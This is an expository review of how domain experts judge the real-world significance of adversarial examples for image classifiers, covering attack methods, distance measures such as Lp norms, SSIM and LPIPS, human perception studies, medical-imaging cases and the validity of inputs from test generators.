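# How domain experts judge the real-world significance of adversarial examples

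## What is an adversarial example, and what would make one matter in practice?

An adversarial example is an input, found by deliberate search, that a machine-learning model gets wrong even though the correct answer has not changed. The usual illustration is a photograph of a panda that a network recognises correctly. After a small, carefully computed change to the pixels, the network labels the picture a gibbon, though a person still sees the same panda. Researchers call the difference between the original and altered inputs the perturbation.

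*Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (Serban, Poll and Visser, 2020) traces deliberate evasion of learned models to 2004, when researchers altered spam emails until simple filters let them through. The term "adversarial example" came about ten years later, in a paper by Christian Szegedy and colleagues that showed how surprisingly small the perturbations that fool image-recognising networks could be. Adversarial examples are still usually graded by perturbation size, but this is less useful to domain experts, people whose trade is the task itself, such as radiologists or vehicle test engineers. They want to know whether the failing input is a valid example of the task, whether it could occur in their work, and whether it would lead to anyone being harmed. The studies that show machine-found failures to domain experts come mostly from medical imaging, driving, robotics and aviation,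 and many of them include very few participants.

### How a search finds a wrong answer

A classifier is a function $f$ that takes an input $x$, such as the pixel values of an image, and returns one label from a fixed list. A training algorithm uses a loss function to measure mistakes on a large set of labeled inputs, and adjusts the classifier's numerical weights until the average loss is low. The trained classifier computes a score for every label and returns the label with the highest score.

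Every possible image can be represented as a point in a space with one dimension per pixel. The classifier divides that space into regions, one or more for each label, and the decision boundary is the surface between them, where two labels tie for the highest score. An image can be far from the boundary in almost every direction and very close to it in a few. People are bad at guessing which directions those are. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, writes in a brief on AI safety that humans cannot always intuit which inputs will be unfamiliar to a model.

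*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) used simple algebra to show why small, targeted changes to an image can greatly change a model's output. If a model's score is a weighted sum of the pixels, $w \cdot x$, then shifting every pixel by a tiny amount $\epsilon$, upward where its weight is positive and downward where it is negative, moves the score by $\epsilon m n$, where $n$ is the number of pixels and $m$ is the average magnitude of the weights. For a million pixels, weights of magnitude 0.001 and a shift of 1 percent of the brightness range, the score moves by 10, although no single pixel has visibly changed. Random noise of the same strength typically moves it by only about 0.01, because the ups and downs mostly cancel. A model can therefore withstand random noise and still fail under a deliberately chosen perturbation of the same size.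 Real networks are not weighted sums, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave enough like them for the same method to work.

Automated search for failing inputs comes in a few families.

- Gradient methods need access to the inside of the model. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from the same 2014 paper, computes how the loss responds to each pixel and takes one step of size $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises it. Projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used as their strongest test, takes many smaller steps and after each one pulls the image back inside the permitted distance.
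- Black-box methods use only the model's outputs. In the evolutionary version by Alzantot, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *GenAttack*, the algorithm starts from a population of randomly perturbed copies, keeps and recombines those that push the model furthest towards a chosen wrong label, adds random mutations, and repeats.
- Search through a generative model drops the original image altogether. Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, trained a network to produce new images of a requested class, then searched over its internal codes for images that a second network, the classifier under test, got wrong.

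Results from generative attacks show how much a classifier's apparent robustness depends on how one searches for errors. Song and colleagues attacked a digit classifier with a mathematical certificate proving that, for 94.2 percent of test images, no perturbation below a stated size could cause an error. They then generated digits from scratch that the classifier got wrong, and crowd workers agreed that 88.8 percent of these were the digit intended. The certificate was sound, but it covered only images close to existing ones, and the generated digits fell outside that range.

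### The formal problem, and what it leaves to a person

Most of the literature works on one optimisation problem. Given an input $x$ with true label $y$, which the model gets right, find an $x'$ such that

$$f(x') \neq y \quad \text{subject to} \quad d(x, x') \leq \epsilon .$$

Here $d$ is a formula that measures how far apart two inputs are, and $\epsilon$ is the largest distance the researcher allows. In a close variant, the researcher looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the model's answer. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) counted well over fifty papers on defences that used the bounded version or something very close to it.

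The condition in this problem compares the model's output with $y$, the label of the original image $x$. The problem doesn't include a correct label for the altered image $x'$. Researchers assume that $y$ still applies because the distance constraint keeps $x'$ close to $x$. They rely on this constraint instead of having a person judge whether $x'$ still shows the same thing.

*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) defines adversarial examples without using a norm bound as a stand-in. It posits a labelling oracle $O$, in practice a panel of people, which returns the true label of any input, or a special "garbage" symbol if nobody could label it. An adversarial example is then any constructed input with $f(x') \neq O(x')$. This is a much better definition, but it is nearly useless as a recipe for software,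 since a search may go through thousands of candidates and a person would have to label each one. A similar difficulty leads to the norm bound in *Cost-Sensitive Robustness against Adversarial Examples* (2018), which starts from an input "visually indistinguishable" from a natural one, a property that depends on human perception and is hard to define rigorously.

The substitution is harmless when $\epsilon$ is very small, because a change finer than the sensor can record cannot alter what an image shows. A larger $\epsilon$ can allow changes that do. Tramèr and colleagues changed 20 pixels of a handwritten 3 so that people read it as a 5, while robust models still classified it as a 3. They also tested a model certified to stay correct on 87 percent of test digits under any pixel changes within a fixed bound. The model agreed with human labellers on 60 percent of images that an algorithm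 had altered within that bound to change what people saw, and on 12 percent of images altered by hand. The certificate still held, but it was based on the original labels, which no longer applied.

Tramèr and colleagues prove that a perfect distance measure, which would fix this problem, is out of reach in general because building one is as hard as solving the classification task itself. If a measure always placed inputs with the same true label closer together than inputs with different ones, anyone could use it to classify a new input perfectly by giving it the label of its nearest labelled neighbour, and someone who could do that would not need adversarial examples.

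Definitions of an adversarial example vary. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) sets three conditions: the original and altered inputs lie within a set distance of each other, they belong to the same class according to a ground truth that models how a human would classify them, and the classifier is right on the original and wrong on the altered version. *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization* (2026), which studies a network that must both locate and score an object in a scan, starts its definition from the minimal perturbation and adds that many applications also require the human reading to stay unchanged. The glossary by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), published by the US standards institute NIST, requires only "a modified testing sample" that makes a deployed model misclassify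 or misbehave, and mentions neither distance nor human judgment.

Goodfellow, who claims credit for the term, said in *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) that an adversarial example does not require a small perturbation. His standard is correct behaviour, and human perception is often only the best available approximation of it. The difference matters in medicine, where a later test can prove a radiologist wrong.

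### Five questions about a failing input

A practitioner with a failing input on the screen has more to ask than how far it lies from the original.

1. Is it valid? A valid input is recognisable as a case of the kind the model exists to handle. The garbage symbol of Tramèr and colleagues marks inputs that fail here, and Song and colleagues gave their crowd workers an "N/A" button for the same purpose.
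2. Is the label preserved? The correct answer for the altered input has to be the same as for the original. Otherwise a model that keeps its old answer is wrong, and one that changes it may be right.
3. Is it realistic? A realistic input looks like something that the real world or a real sensor would produce. This asks for more than validity: a cartoon of a dog is recognisably a dog, but no wildlife camera will record one.
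4. Could it arise, by chance or by attack? Looking real is no guarantee of ever turning up. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Operational Adversarial Examples for Reliable Deep Learning*, cite a finding about conventional software in which roughly a third of the bugs would take 5,000 years of normal use to show themselves, and they think it unwise to spend a whole testing budget on the equivalent in neural networks.
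5. Does the error have consequences? A label does harm only through what happens next. Gilmer and colleagues point out that designers of self-driving cars must in any case build control systems that cope with missed stop signs, since no detector catches them all.

An invented case shows how the answers can differ. A hospital uses a classifier to sort incoming chest X-rays into "normal" and "needs attention", and films labeled normal wait until the next day. One film shows a collapsed lung, and the model labels it "needs attention". A gradient search then adds a faint texture across the whole film, just visible on a good monitor, and the model now labels the film "normal".

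A radiologist can easily recognise the image as a chest X-ray, so the input is valid. The edge of the collapsed lung is still there, so the label is preserved. The perturbation is unrealistic, because no X-ray detector produces a texture like that. It won't arise by chance either, because a million pixels would have to change in line with the model's weights. An attacker could add it, but would need access to the image before it reaches the model and a reason to make a sick patient look well. The consequences depend on the hospital. The mistake does little harm if a radiologist looks at every film that morning anyway, but it delays the patient's care if the film is left overnight.

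Suppose a different perturbation erases the thin line that marks the edge of the collapsed lung, and the model calls the film normal. The altered film still looks like an ordinary chest X-ray, but a radiologist would now call it normal too, so the label is not preserved and the model has arguably made no error, even though the patient still has a collapsed lung. Before counting errors, researchers have to decide whether "the correct answer" means what the film shows or what is wrong with the patient. Under the textbook definition, which uses a human classifier as ground truth, it means what the film shows.

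Suppose instead that the search varies the exposure and the patient's posture rather than single pixels, and that the model misses the collapsed lung when the film is a little dark and the patient has turned a few degrees. Measured pixel by pixel, this film is much further from the original than any $\epsilon$ a researcher would normally allow. It is also valid, correctly labelled, realistic, and likely to occur by accident in any busy department. The textured film is the more striking failure when ranked by distance, but the dark film matters more to a hospital that has no particular reason to expect an attack.

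### Chance and attack

A hospital that does have enemies might reverse that order, which is why the distinction between safety and security matters in practice. Safety concerns unintended failures, while security concerns failures that someone causes deliberately. Serban and colleagues cite both as reasons to study adversarial examples, since attackers might use them and their existence shows that a model lacks robustness, which may rule the model out for some applications.

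For safety, analysts estimate how likely an input is to arise by using the operational profile, the distribution of inputs that a system will meet in use. This does not work for security, because an attacker chooses the input, and one that would never occur naturally may appear once it becomes profitable. Zhao and colleagues restrict their method to natural causes because they see no good way to describe an attacker's behaviour as a distribution over inputs. A security analyst instead needs a threat model, a statement of what an attacker wants, knows and can do. Serban and colleagues warn that a threat model describes a hypothetical attacker, who may have little in common with any real one.

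Gilmer and colleagues use the stop sign, the field's stock example, to distinguish safety from security. Safety hazards include signs that blow over in the wind, junctions that lack a sign they should have, and pedestrians wearing shirts with road signs printed on them. For security, an attacker who wants a crash can put a bag over the sign or knock it down, which requires no knowledge of machine learning and is more likely to work than subtly altering pixels. The subtly altered sign that researchers liked to cite is therefore a poor example of either concern.

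An input's realism is decent evidence that it might occur by accident, but in an attack realism matters only if someone is watching. A thief trying to unlock a stolen phone that uses face recognition can hold anything in front of the camera, whereas a banned visitor walking past security guards needs a disguise that passes for an ordinary uncovered face.

The professional literatures have split along the same line, between security and safety. Vassilev and colleagues exclude failures that don't involve adversarial use, such as plain inaccuracy, from their taxonomy. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kroening and colleagues, 2018) starts instead from product certification in industries such as aviation and cars. It treats resistance to small input changes as something a manufacturer should demonstrate before deployment, whether or not anybody means harm.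 The terminology can blur this distinction. *Boosting Imperceptibility of Stable Diffusion-based Adversarial Examples Generation with Momentum* (2024) uses "natural adversarial examples" to mean unaltered real-world images that a classifier gets wrong, which are a safety problem even though "adversarial" suggests a security one.

"Operational relevance" has no standard definition. As a working definition, a failing input is operationally relevant if it is valid, could arise in actual use by chance or by attack, and leads to an error with consequences. Label preservation is implicit, because if the correct label changes, the model's output may not be an error. Realism is not required, so that cases like the stolen phone still count. The closest published concept is the "operational" adversarial example of Zhao and colleagues, which has a relatively high chance of occurring in future use. This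 is stricter than realism, as they intend, but it excludes attackers and does not account for harm, so a common, trivial mistake would rank above a rare, fatal one.

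## What do distance measures capture, and what do they miss?

Any search that limits the size of a perturbation needs a formula for that size, written as $d(x, x')$ in the optimisation problem above. No formula is obviously right. In *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers*, Modas (2022) describes the $L_p$ norm of the perturbation as a common proxy for what people can perceive.

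### What each measure compares

If $\delta_i$ is the change to pixel $i$, the $L_p$ norm of a perturbation is

$$\|\delta\|_p = \Big(\sum_i |\delta_i|^p\Big)^{1/p} .$$

$L_2$ is the straight-line distance between two images treated as points in space. $L_1$ adds up the absolute changes. As $p$ grows, the largest change increasingly dominates, and in the limit $L_\infty$ is the largest change to any single pixel. $L_0$, which doesn't strictly follow from the formula, counts the pixels that changed, regardless of how much. No $L_p$ norm depends on where pixels lie in relation to one another. Shuffling the pixels of both images in the same way leaves every norm unchanged, even though nobody could recognise either picture afterwards.

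Medical-imaging papers often report the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), where a higher value means the two images are closer. PSNR is the $L_2$ distance on an inverted logarithmic scale, so for images of the same size, PSNR and $L_2$ always rank perturbations in the same order of closeness.

The structural similarity index (SSIM) does use position. As *Seeing Eye to AI?* (2025) explains, it compares local patterns of pixel intensity after adjusting for brightness and contrast. A small window slides across both images, and at each stop the score is

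$$\text{SSIM} = \frac{(2\mu_x\mu_{x'} + C_1)(2\sigma_{xx'} + C_2)}{(\mu_x^2 + \mu_{x'}^2 + C_1)(\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_{x'}^2 + C_2)} ,$$

where $\mu$ is the mean brightness inside the window, $\sigma^2$ the variance, $\sigma_{xx'}$ the covariance of the two patches, and $C_1$ and $C_2$ are small constants that keep the fraction stable. The final score is the average over all windows. It is 1 for identical images and can fall as low as −1.

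Learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS) swaps pixels for the internal activations of a neural network that has already learned to recognise objects. In the version that *GreedyPixel* (2025) gives,

$$\text{LPIPS}(x, x') = \sum_l \frac{1}{H_l W_l} \sum_{h,w} w_l \,\big\|\hat\phi_l(x)_{hw} - \hat\phi_l(x')_{hw}\big\|_2^2 ,$$

$\hat\phi_l$ is the normalised output of layer $l$, $H_l$ and $W_l$ are that layer's height and width, and researchers fit the weights $w_l$ to human judgments of similarity. A distance of zero means no difference. Later measures such as DreamSim use the same idea with different networks and human data.

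The Fréchet inception distance (FID) is a different kind of measure, because it scores sets of images. *Learning a Maximum Entropy Model for Visual Textures using Diffusion* (2026) draws the line clearly: LPIPS and DreamSim measure the distance between two images, FID the distance between two distributions. The software passes every image in each set through a recognition network called Inception, summarises each set by the mean $m$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of the resulting features, and computes

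$$\text{FID} = \|m_1 - m_2\|^2 + \operatorname{Tr}\big(\Sigma_1 + \Sigma_2 - 2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\big) .$$

FID is computed over a set of images, so a single failing input has no FID. *M3-Score* (2026) points out that, for synthetic radiology images, one value for a whole set also does not show which images are faulty or how.

### Three edits to one film

Suppose we compare three edits to a chest film of 100 by 100 pixels, with values from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The film has an even mid-grey background and one nodule, 5 by 5 pixels and 0.3 brighter than its surroundings. The first edit adds noise by moving every pixel up or down at random by 8/255, a limit researchers often use. The second erases the nodule. The third brightens the whole film by 0.1.

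When every changed pixel moves by the same amount, $L_2$ is that amount times the square root of the number of changed pixels. $L_2$ is therefore $100 \times 8/255 \approx 3.1$ for the noise, $5 \times 0.3 = 1.5$ for erasing the nodule, and $100 \times 0.1 = 10$ for brightening.

| Edit | $L_0$ | $L_2$ | $L_\infty$ | SSIM | Does the diagnosis change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise of 8/255 | 10,000 | 3.1 | 0.03 | about 0.5 | no |
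| Nodule erased | 25 | 1.5 | 0.3 | above 0.97 | yes |
| Brightened by 0.1 | 10,000 | 10 | 0.1 | 0.98 | no |

Erasing the nodule is the smallest edit by $L_2$ and the only one that changes the diagnosis. If a researcher sets the limit at 3.2 to allow the noise, that limit also allows erasing the nodule but rules out brightening the film, which radiologists do themselves on the viewing screen.

SSIM does no better here. The SSIM column assumes the usual constants and a window of 11 by 11 pixels, and only 225 of the 8,100 window positions touch the nodule, so its disappearance hardly moves the average. The noise scores far worse because a flat background has no pattern of its own to outweigh it. (A real film has more texture, and the gap would be smaller.)

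$L_\infty$ ranks the erased nodule as the largest change, but only because this nodule is bright. A faint shadow, 0.03 brighter than the lung around it, can be erased without changing any pixel by more than 8/255.

A distance limit can admit a change that alters the right answer, or exclude one that no expert would mind. Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018) argue in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples* that being close under an $L_p$ norm is neither sufficient nor necessary for two images to look alike to a person. Much of the later criticism of distance limits starts from their paper.

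### Changes that stay within the limit and alter the answer

Sharif and colleagues recruited 399 people online and asked them to name what they saw in small pictures, either handwritten digits or photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle. Each person saw one of three sets: unaltered images, adversarial examples meant to fool only the model, or images with edits of about the same size under the norm that were designed to mislead people as well. The percentages are the share of answers that matched the original label.

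| Norm and images | Size of change | Unaltered | Meant to fool the model | Meant to fool people too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $L_0$, digits | 4 to 5% of pixels | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| $L_2$, photographs | 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| $L_\infty$, photographs | 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

People who saw the misleading digits got them wrong with an average confidence of 4.2 out of 5. In the $L_\infty$ test, even the ordinary attack lowered people's accuracy by 12 percentage points, so 0.1 was already too large a limit for these thumbnails.

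The result concerns what a norm permits, which may differ from what attacks normally produce. Sharif and colleagues say that earlier adversarial examples may well have been imperceptible, since an algorithm designed to fool a model doesn't need to turn a 3 into a 5. They also concede that a tighter limit might rule out the misleading images but could rule out the real attacks too.

Tramèr and colleagues used the same gap to create a second kind of attack, the invariance-based adversarial example. This is an input altered within the distance limit so that its true label changes but the model's answer does not. The 3 that people read as a 5, described earlier, is one example. In the X-ray case, a model that still reports a nodule after an edit has erased it makes the same mistake, if "correct" means what the film shows.

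To turn one digit into another automatically, an algorithm found the closest training image of a different digit, allowing small rotations and shifts. It then copied over only the parts of the difference needed to change how the digit read. An attack succeeded if at least 70 percent of 40 human judges agreed on a new label. By that standard, 55 of 100 digits changed identity under $L_0$, with about 26 of the 784 pixels altered. Under an $L_\infty$ limit of 0.4, the algorithm succeeded on 37 of 100 digits, while a researcher working by hand with an image editor succeeded on 88 percent.

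Models built to resist perturbations did worse on these images than a model with no defence. Training a model to ignore every change below a certain size also trains it to ignore small changes that alter how people label an image. On the successful $L_0$ examples, the undefended network matched people's labels 80 percent of the time, compared with 38 percent for a network hardened against $L_0$ changes. Under the $L_\infty$ limit of 0.4, the undefended network matched them 51 percent of the time and one of the robust networks 8 percent.

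Tramèr and colleagues used handwritten digits, a toy problem, because no other image task had models that were robust to large perturbations. For natural photographs, they argue that a small object takes up few pixels, so replacing it produces only a small $L_2$ distance. They replaced a goldfinch with a pineapple at an $L_2$ distance of 19, while random noise at the same distance, spread over the whole photograph, was invisible. The argument applies directly to radiology, where the object of interest is often small.

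### Harmless changes that break the limit

Distance measures can also make the opposite error and overstate a small visual change. Sharif and colleagues cite earlier work in which slightly rotating and shifting a photograph of a dog made a network classify it as a cat, and doing the same to a horse made the network classify it as a truck. The altered pictures look almost the same as the originals to a person, but they are very far from them by every norm because nearly all the pixels change. At least 3,010 of the 3,072 values in each image had changed, and the $L_2$ distance was at least 15.8, compared with the limit of 6 in the study above. Defences designed for $L_p$-bounded changes failed on these images.

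SSIM can also rate similar-looking images as different and different-looking images as similar. The shifted horse image had an SSIM of only 0.36 with its original. When Sharif and colleagues swapped the faces of the actors Judi Dench and Daniel Craig, the two pictures had an SSIM of 0.95, higher than the 0.87 between one of them and a noisy copy of itself.

Newer measures still have this problem. *Benchmarking the Alignment of Data-Quality Metrics, Human Judgment and Land-Cover Segmentation Performance* (2026) tested FID, LPIPS, SSIM and PSNR on satellite images. All four responded to severe degradation such as heavy noise, but the size of their responses to harmless geometric changes did not match how sensitive people were to those changes. The paper concludes that better scores are not direct evidence that images look better.

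### How well do the scores track what people see?

Fezza, Bakhti and colleagues (2019) compared distance measures with human judgments in *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification*. They attacked 12 photographs with six methods at five strengths each, producing 360 images. Eighteen lay people compared every image with its original on a five-point scale from "imperceptible" to "very annoying". The researchers then computed how closely each measure's ranking followed the human one, where 1 is perfect agreement.

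The abstract states that $L_p$ norms do not correlate with human judgment, but the paper's results contradict this for two of the three norms. $L_\infty$ had a rank correlation of only 0.645, but $L_0$ reached 0.915 and $L_2$ reached 0.958, higher than SSIM at 0.939. The best measure, MAD, reached 0.973. PSNR is among the recommended replacements for the norms, but it is $L_2$ in another unit, so its rank correlation is necessarily the same 0.958.

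$L_\infty$ came last at predicting what people notice, but *Defense Against the Dark Arts* presents it as the better choice for a different job, guaranteeing that the label stays the same. Among handwritten digits, the closest 3 and 7 by $L_0$ differ in only 63 pixels, but at least one of those pixels goes all the way from black to white, so $L_\infty$ puts the two digits as far apart as it can. $L_0$, $L_1$ and $L_2$ all place some pairs of different digits closer together than a digit and a noisy copy of itself. A measure can therefore be good at protecting labels and poor at predicting what people notice, and protecting labels matters more to experts who want to know whether the right answer has changed.

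Correlations above 0.9 are also partly due to the study's design. The perturbations ranged from invisible to grotesque, all came from the same family of gradient attacks, and people saw each image beside its original. A much larger study, *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025), removed those advantages. In it, 346 people rated images one at a time, without seeing the original, on a scale from "definitely modified" (−2) to "definitely real" (+2). Three of the six attacks recoloured photographs, and the other three used diffusion models, the technology behind current image generators.

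None of the six attacks passed as real. Unaltered photographs received average ratings between 0.6 and 1.0, and attacked ones between −0.5 and −1.7. None of the 15 measures that compare an image with its original, including LPIPS and SSIM, correlated reliably with the ratings. The most consistent, a newer measure called TOPIQ, had a rank correlation of 0.46 on the simplest recolouring attack and about zero on another.

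Some of this is noise in the ratings. One attack produced so many images that each received fewer than two ratings on average. But images from another attack, AdvPP, received about ten each, and the best of the 15 measures still reached only 0.10 there. The raters' task had also changed. The measures compute how far an image has moved from its original, but the raters never saw the original and could only judge whether the picture looked plausible. An attack that redraws a scene convincingly will therefore score badly even though the result looks fine. For domain experts, judging without the original is usually the more realistic situation, since a radiologist, for example, has no unaltered film for comparison.

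Fazlija and colleagues also computed a Fréchet distance for each attack, using a newer network in place of Inception. It ranked the attack that people found most obvious as the best of the six, with a score of 147, and the least obvious as the worst, with 1,865. They call this alarming, but part of the result is probably due to sample size. The most obvious attack succeeded on about 2,700 photographs and the least obvious on about 240, and Fréchet distances tend to be higher for small sets. *Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization* (2026) warns about FID on small adversarial sets for this reason.

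That paper deals with the disagreement between measures by reporting nine of them, which is sensible disclosure but doesn't produce a valid test. Sharif and colleagues noted that requiring an image to pass several limits at once excludes even more of the harmless changes, while accepting an image that passes any one of them admits even more of the harmful ones.

### Medical images

Almost all of the human ratings so far come from lay people looking at everyday photographs. *Metrics that matter* (2025) found that PSNR and forms of SSIM were the most common measures in 28 papers on synthetic medical images, although it says that clinicians' judgment should ideally be the gold standard. *M3-Score* cites clinical examples from several types of scan in which SSIM and PSNR missed local structural errors.

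Few studies directly compare distance measures with radiologists' judgments. *Evaluating the Safety of Deep Learning-Based Brain MRI Reconstruction* (2026) reviewed software that rebuilds brain scans from incomplete data, covering 84 studies that reported fidelity measures and 57 reader studies. Where fidelity measures had been compared with readers' assessments, the agreement was partial and depended on the conditions. None of the reviewed studies reported a rank correlation between a pixel-based measure and radiologists' diagnostic assessment, as Fezza and colleagues did for lay viewers' judgments.

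Two studies come closer to filling this gap. *Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning* (2026) made 1,571 altered films by changing settings such as contrast and sharpness on the scanner's display, then asked experts how usable each film was for diagnosis, to compare their ranking with those of PSNR, SSIM and other measures. A 2026 experiment by another group, discussed with the diagnostic studies below, compared such measures with a clinician's reading of attacked chest X-rays.

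Basing FID and LPIPS on networks trained on medical images instead of everyday photographs has mixed results. *The limits of reconstruction fidelity and evaluation in medical image synthesis* (2026) introduced deliberate faults into synthetic CT scans and chest X-rays, and no measure caught every kind of fault across 233 settings. On chest X-rays, a network trained on radiology images detected brightness shifts earlier, but one trained on everyday photographs was more sensitive to poor image quality and to anatomy that did not fit together.

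Researchers can also train a measure directly on experts' judgments. The brain MRI review describes networks trained on radiologists' preferences that predicted expert rankings 75 to 79 percent of the time, although the radiologists agreed with one another only about 62 percent of the time. *CLPIPS* (2026) similarly retrains LPIPS on people's rankings of AI-generated pictures. This approach looks the most promising, though the proof by Tramèr and colleagues mentioned earlier implies that a measure good enough to protect a diagnosis amounts to a second diagnostic model that makes its own mistakes.

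### Replacing the formula with a person

*Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (Salamati, Soudjani and Majumdar, 2019) removed the distance formula from the search. It used CMA-ES, an evolutionary algorithm that keeps a bell-shaped probability distribution over possible images and improves it each round.

1. The algorithm draws a batch of candidate images from the distribution.
2. The classifier labels each candidate. Any candidate that keeps the original label appears on the screen as a black square.
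3. A person compares the remaining candidates with the original and picks the few that look closest to it.
4. The algorithm moves and reshapes the distribution towards those picks, then draws the next batch.

This works because CMA-ES requires only a selection of the best candidates, not a measure of how much better they are. People, including specialists, are much better at choosing than at putting numbers on similarity. In the brain MRI review, radiologists agreed with each other 70 percent of the time when they ranked images, but only 25 percent when they scored them on a scale.

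The workload is bearable. When the search varied only a picture's colours, three rounds were enough, each with 20 candidates and five picks. Changing individual pixels took up to 180 rounds of four candidates each.

To check that the outcome did not depend on who judged the images, Salamati and colleagues asked 20 students and researchers to pick the five images closest to each of ten originals, from up to 20 options. On average, a participant differed from the group by 0.73 picks, and the $L_1$ norm by 1.18. People were more consistent with each other than with the norm, but the gap was less than half a pick and the test used only ten originals.

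They also attacked digit classifiers trained to withstand $L_\infty$ perturbations. At the tightest perturbation limit, the fast gradient sign method never succeeded, while the perception-based search succeeded 47 percent of the time. At the loosest limit, the rates were 37 and 83 percent. The comparison was uneven because the gradient method had to stay inside the limit, while the perception-based search only had to produce digits that people could still read. Still, the results show that a model's robustness inside the limit is a poor guide to its robustness on readable images outside it.

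An expert task would need a different instruction. Someone asked to pick the film that looks closest to the original might well choose the one without the nodule, since it differs in only 25 pixels. It would be more useful to ask whether the radiology report would be the same, but that would require a radiologist in every round.

### Why researchers keep using norms

Norms are still the standard despite much criticism, and one advantage they have is that they are exact. Two laboratories that compute the $L_2$ distance between the same two images get the same number, so they can use it to compare their models. Learned measures, however, depend on the network inside them. In *The limits of reconstruction fidelity and evaluation in medical image synthesis*, changing that network altered whether a measure detected a fault, or how severe the fault had to be for the measure to detect it, in 38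 percent of the CT comparisons and 61 percent of the chest X-ray ones.

A learned measure is also a neural network that an attacker can fool. *Do Underwater Image Quality Metrics Agree with Human Perception?* (2026) attacked five quality measures using raw, colour-tinted underwater photographs. Ten steps of projected gradient descent, changing no pixel by more than 2/255, raised the raw photo's score above that of the enhancement people had rated best, on all five measures and in all 150 scenes. PSNR correctly showed that the photo had hardly changed. LPIPS and DreamSim differ from these quality measures in that they compare pairs of images, but they are vulnerable too, according to *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025), and several groups have trained hardened versions. An automated search that tries to keep a learned distance low will therefore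 tend to find images on which the measure is wrong.

Norms also make proofs possible, such as the robustness certificates described earlier, because the set of permitted images has a simple shape. But nobody knows how to define the set of "all films that a radiologist would read the same way" precisely enough to prove anything about it.

For practitioners, the most important argument is that robustness to tiny changes is necessary, even if it isn't sufficient. *Critical Checkpoints for Evaluating Defence Models Against Adversarial Attack and Robustness* (2022) makes a cautious version of this argument, that a defence that does badly under these norms is much more likely to fail in real use. If a change is too small to alter what any expert sees, a model that changes its answer is wrong, and showing this doesn't require a debate about perception. Passing the test shows much less, as in the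 example of the rotated dog. Whether real attackers would keep to such limits is a separate question, discussed later.

How well the test works depends on its limit, though. Tramèr and colleagues found that even digit models trained against $L_\infty$ changes smaller than 0.1 were more prone to invariance errors than undefended ones. Adding small rotations and shifts to the training narrowed the gap but did not close it. The largest safe limit also varies from image to image. Sharif and colleagues considered setting a separate limit for each image, but saw no way to do it at scale without a new automated method or a person checking every case. For the chest film, an $L_\infty$ limit has to stay well below the contrast of the faintest lesion the model is supposed to catch, and radiologists have to supply that number.

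## Do people accept machine-generated test inputs as valid, and can software stand in for them?

Limiting how much an input is altered does not guarantee that it is still valid and has the same correct answer, so a person has to check it. Software testers have many inputs to check because they use test input generators, programs that produce hundreds of inputs on which a model errs, to find weaknesses before users do. A tester learns very little from a model's error on a generated image if nobody can tell what the image shows.

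Conventional software can reject invalid input. For example, a square-root function can raise an error for a negative number. Image classifiers usually have no such check. *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (Riccio and Tonella, 2022) gives the example of an animal classifier that names an animal even when the picture shows a car. The study compared five test generators, using 220 human assessors and two automated validators, which are programs that check whether an input is valid.

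### Three ways of making a test input

A generator usually starts from a seed, an input that the model classifies correctly, and modifies it until the model's answer changes. It then records the new answer as an error, on the assumption that the correct answer is still the same. The five generators differ in what they modify.

DeepXplore and DLFuzz create test inputs by altering an image's pixels. DeepXplore brightens or darkens the whole image, covers part of it with a patch of random pixels, or changes random squares, while DLFuzz adds faint noise. Riccio and Tonella consider such inputs more relevant to security than to ordinary testing, because a working camera rarely corrupts a picture in these ways.

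Sinvad and Feature Perturbations make test images by changing values inside a generative model, a network that turns a short list of numbers, called the latent vector, into an image. A small change to the vector can alter a digit's slant or an animal's pose and still give a clean image. Sinvad adds a random value to one number in the vector. Feature Perturbations changes the output of the network's early layers but keeps the values within the range that occurred in training.

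DeepJanus edits a model of the input. It converts a handwritten digit into a vector drawing, moves the control points that define the strokes, and converts the drawing back into pixels. This only works where someone can build a suitable model, and Riccio and Tonella found none for photographs.

### What people accepted

The study used three tasks: handwritten digits (MNIST), small colour crops of house numbers (SVHN), and everyday photographs (ImageNet). To limit the cost, Riccio and Tonella used a single starting class for each task, the digit 5 for the first two and pizza for the third. Each generator produced 100 digits and 100 house numbers, and all but DeepJanus also produced 20 pizzas. Two people saw each image and either chose a class or said that it did not belong to the task. If the two disagreed about validity, the researchers discarded the image.

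In the table, the first figure is the share of images that people accepted as valid. The second is the share of those images that kept their original label.

| Generator | Handwritten digits | House numbers | Pizza |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore (pixels) | 81% / 92% | 77% / 79% | 90% / 94% |
| DLFuzz (pixels) | 100% / 99% | 96% / 50% | 100% / 95% |
| Sinvad (latent space) | 100% / 58% | 90% / 9% | 60% / 83% |
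| Feature Perturbations (latent space) | 99% / 54% | 81% / 46% | 100% / 100% |
| DeepJanus (strokes) | 100% / 93% | 61% / 9% | – |

People accepted most of the images as valid, but many no longer showed what the generator assumed they did. The worst case was Sinvad's house numbers, which were all assumed to show a 5. People found 90 percent of them valid, but only 9 percent of those still showed a 5, and about six tests out of 100 were usable. People read one of the other valid images as a 1, so a classifier that answered 1 would be right.

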